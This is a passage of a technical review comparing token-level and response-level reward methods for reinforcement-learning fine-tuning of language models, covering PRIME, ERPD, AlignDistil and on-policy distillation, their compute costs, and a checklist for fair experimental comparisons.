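*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a comparison that is fairer to the response-level method. Its method, PRIME, trains on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and learns an implicit reward from the outcomes, without preference pairs. If r is the implicit reward of a whole response, the reward model is trained to push σ(r) towards 1 for correct responses and towards 0 for incorrect ones. The policy's advantage at each token adds the later token rewards to the outcome of the whole response, after subtracting a baseline from each.

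The reward model learns from the policy's newest responses at every step, so it adapts as the policy changes. A reward model that had extra training beforehand and then stayed fixed gave worse results than one that started as a copy of the initial policy and kept learning. AlignDistil's teacher stays fixed, so it can't adapt this way.

The response-level baseline used the same checked outcomes as PRIME and subtracted from each response's outcome the average outcome of the other responses to the same prompt. Both methods started from a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 28.8% on seven benchmarks. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0% and the baseline 36.9%. PRIME had already reached 36.8% after 80 updates, a third as many. Measured by the reward during training, Cui and colleagues reported that PRIME was 2.5 times as fast as the baseline.

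This is better evidence of speed than AlignDistil's test, because the rival method has a proper baseline and the benchmarks check real answers. It doesn't show that PRIME produces a better final model, since the rival's training stopped at 240 updates, while PRIME's continued to 592 and reached 43.9%. PRIME also needs outcomes to learn from, so it can't replace preference training for open-ended prompts. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes it as applicable only to tasks with binary outcomes.

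RTO showed a similar saving with preference data. It matched PPO's final AlpacaEval score with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more data after PPO had levelled off.

### What the theory of speed assumes

Zhong and colleagues offer two theoretical explanations for RTO's efficiency. One counts how many responses a learner must try before it finds the best one. Let A be the number of possible tokens at each position, H the length of a response and ξ a number such that some response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ) under an ideal policy. A learner that receives only a score for the whole response may need A^H tries, while one that receives the ideal policy's log-probability for each token needs at most A^(ξ+1) or A^H, whichever is smaller.

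With ten possible tokens at each of 20 positions and a best response with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000, the numbers are 10²⁰ for response-level rewards and 10,000 for token-level rewards. The second number is smaller because an opening can be abandoned as soon as its probability falls below 1 in 1,000, since adding more tokens can't raise that probability.

The gap is so large partly because the learner treats every response as unrelated to the others. A language model generalises, so it doesn't have to try every response, even when each response gets only a single score. The token rewards here are also exact, whereas a real implicit reward contains errors.

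The other result is about learning token rewards from preference pairs. It assumes that each token's reward is a weighted sum of d known features. The learner estimates the weights, lowers its estimate wherever the data are thin and finds the exact best policy for the resulting reward. The shortfall from the best possible policy is then at most

2ϱ · (average uncertainty) − β · (average KL divergence)

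Both averages are taken over the best policy's responses. The uncertainty falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs, if the pairs cover those responses well enough.

The factor ϱ grows with √d, but it also contains a term that grows roughly as e^(HLB), where L and B limit the size of the features and weights. HLB is the largest total reward a response can have. If HLB is 2, the term is about 7.5. If responses become ten times as long and the limits per token stay the same, the term rises to nearly 500 million. The guarantee is therefore useful only if total rewards stay small as responses get longer. It also covers a different algorithm from the one in the experiments, which use DPO and PPO and make no deduction for uncertainty. It does not compare token-level with response-level training.

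*Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* claims that finding the best next token takes one step with a full distribution, as many steps as there are tokens in the vocabulary with token-level rewards, and exponentially many with a response-level reward. The single step is possible only because preference training has already produced the advantages. The two models that provide those advantages also provide token-level rewards for the whole vocabulary in one pass, so token-level rewards don't need a separate step for each token either.

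These arguments make it plausible that accurate token-level rewards speed up learning. They don't contradict Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem that response totals can be nearly as informative, because the theorem rests on different assumptions about the data.

### When the teacher has no extra information

In most of these experiments, the token-level method had a resource that the response-level method lacked, such as a larger teacher or an additional trained model. Chen and colleagues remove this difference in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (ERPD). They sample 16 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems and train a teacher on this fixed set for many more updates than usual. They then train the original model on the same responses, using the log-ratio between the teacher and the original model as each token's advantage. Teacher and student have the same starting point and the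 same data, so any improvement over the teacher comes from the distillation.

With ordinary teachers, the student's average accuracy on five benchmarks ranged from 0.1 points below the teacher's to 1.3 points above it. On Qwen3-4B, the best teacher raised the average from 68.5% to 72.9% and distillation added another 0.4 points, so most of the improvement came from training the teacher.

Some students that beat their teachers may also have had poorly tuned teachers. One student reached 65.1% on a benchmark where its teacher scored 61.0%, but a teacher trained with a weaker KL penalty reached 67.6% without distillation. The student reached only 61.2% when Chen and colleagues changed the training signal from the fixed log-ratio to the difference between the teacher and the current student. That difference shrinks as the student approaches the teacher, whereas the fixed log-ratio keeps pushing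 the student in the same direction, much as extrapolation does.

The more useful effect was less drift from the original model. In one run with only ten distillation updates, the student kept over half of the teacher's improvement with a quarter of its KL divergence. This left room for more training. After three rounds, each with a new teacher and new data, the student's average rose from 67.9% to 76.4%. Without distillation, a second round of training raised the teacher's average only from 73.8% to 74.0%, although that comparison stopped after two rounds.

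In ERPD, the whole procedure took about 20 hours on a 3-billion-parameter model and reached 73.3% on one set of competition problems. Ordinary on-policy reinforcement learning reached 68.5% after 21 hours and fell to 66.8% after 31. Chen and colleagues chose their settings using the same problems, so ERPD's lead is probably somewhat inflated. The teachers also learned from checked answers, so the result may not carry over to preference training.

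### Compute, and the cost of the teacher

PRIME needs fewer updates than response-level training, but its extra models add compute to each one. If a forward pass counts as one unit and a training pass as three, as before, the response-level method it is compared with uses about 4 units per response token. PRIME adds a pass through the reference model, and a scoring pass and a training pass through the reward model, for a total of about 9. A 2.5-fold reduction in updates therefore saves only about 10% of the compute. The saving in hours should be larger, because generating text takes much of the time and PRIME generates no more of it per update.

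Each AlignDistil update takes less compute than a PPO update, but AlignDistil first requires two DPO runs. Including those runs, it uses less compute than PPO only if PPO needs more than about 1.6 times as many updates. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many updates PPO needs to reach the same quality, so their convergence test doesn't show which method uses less compute overall.

The best-known efficiency claims are about a different kind of teacher. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the technical report on Alibaba's Qwen3 models reports that on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Thinking Machines Lab reports reproducing Qwen3's result at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning, and a summary of its post gives the efficiency gain as 50 to 100 times.

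The news site Maginative reports in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* that distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920. It credits these figures to Thinking Machines Lab, but they may come from Qwen's report, because their ratio matches the one Hugging Face attributes to Qwen3.

Such large savings depend on already having a good teacher. Suppose that training the teacher also takes 17,920 GPU hours. Training the teacher and one student then takes 19,720 hours, 10% more than training the student directly with reinforcement learning. With ten students, the total is 35,920 hours, compared with 179,200 for training each one directly, a saving of 80%. Qwen3 fits the second case well, since one large model taught several smaller ones.

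Developers now use on-policy distillation in some of the largest post-training runs. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia used more than ten teachers, each trained for its own field, to guide one student on the student's own responses. VESSL AI, an AI infrastructure company, lists DeepSeek-V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models that combine specialists in this way. DeepSeek-V4 uses reverse KL over the full vocabulary, and MiMo-V2-Flash uses a policy-gradient loss.

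This adoption shows that matching a teacher token by token works at large scale. It is only indirect evidence for AlignDistil, because these teachers are stronger or specialist models, and the student gains abilities from them that it would otherwise have to learn itself. AlignDistil's teacher combines a preference-trained model with its reference model, so the student can gain only what the preference data taught. Developers who use specialist teachers still have to train those specialists by other methods first.

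### A checklist for fair comparisons

A developer who wants to know whether token-level training is worth using can avoid most of the problems above with the following checks.

1. Start every method from the same checkpoint and give it the same prompts and preference pairs. If the token-level method learns from a larger model, let the response-level method use that model as a reward model.

2. Include a version that adds up the token rewards and gives the total at the end of the response. This is the most direct test of whether the timing of the reward matters. For distillation, also include a version that uses only the sampled token and ignores later rewards, to measure the benefit of the full distribution.

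3. Give the response-level method a good baseline, such as the average score of several other responses to the same prompt. Tune its learning rate, batch size and KL coefficient with as many trial runs as the token-level method gets.

4. Include methods that need little extra work, such as DPO with a smaller coefficient and direct distillation from the preference-trained model. A complicated teacher has to beat these as well as PPO.

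5. Record updates, generated tokens, GPU hours and peak memory separately. Count the preference training, the reward model and the teacher, then report a second total for developers who already have those models.

6. Track progress with checked answers, human ratings or a judge that played no part in training. Plot quality against both updates and GPU hours, and report the time each method takes to reach the same quality.

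7. Continue each run until its quality on held-out prompts stops improving. Compare the best checkpoints at similar response lengths and a similar KL divergence from the starting model.

8. Repeat the main comparison with at least three random seeds and at more than one model size. For AlignDistil, a useful next test would be a 7- or 8-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size, against PPO and a REINFORCE method with a group baseline.
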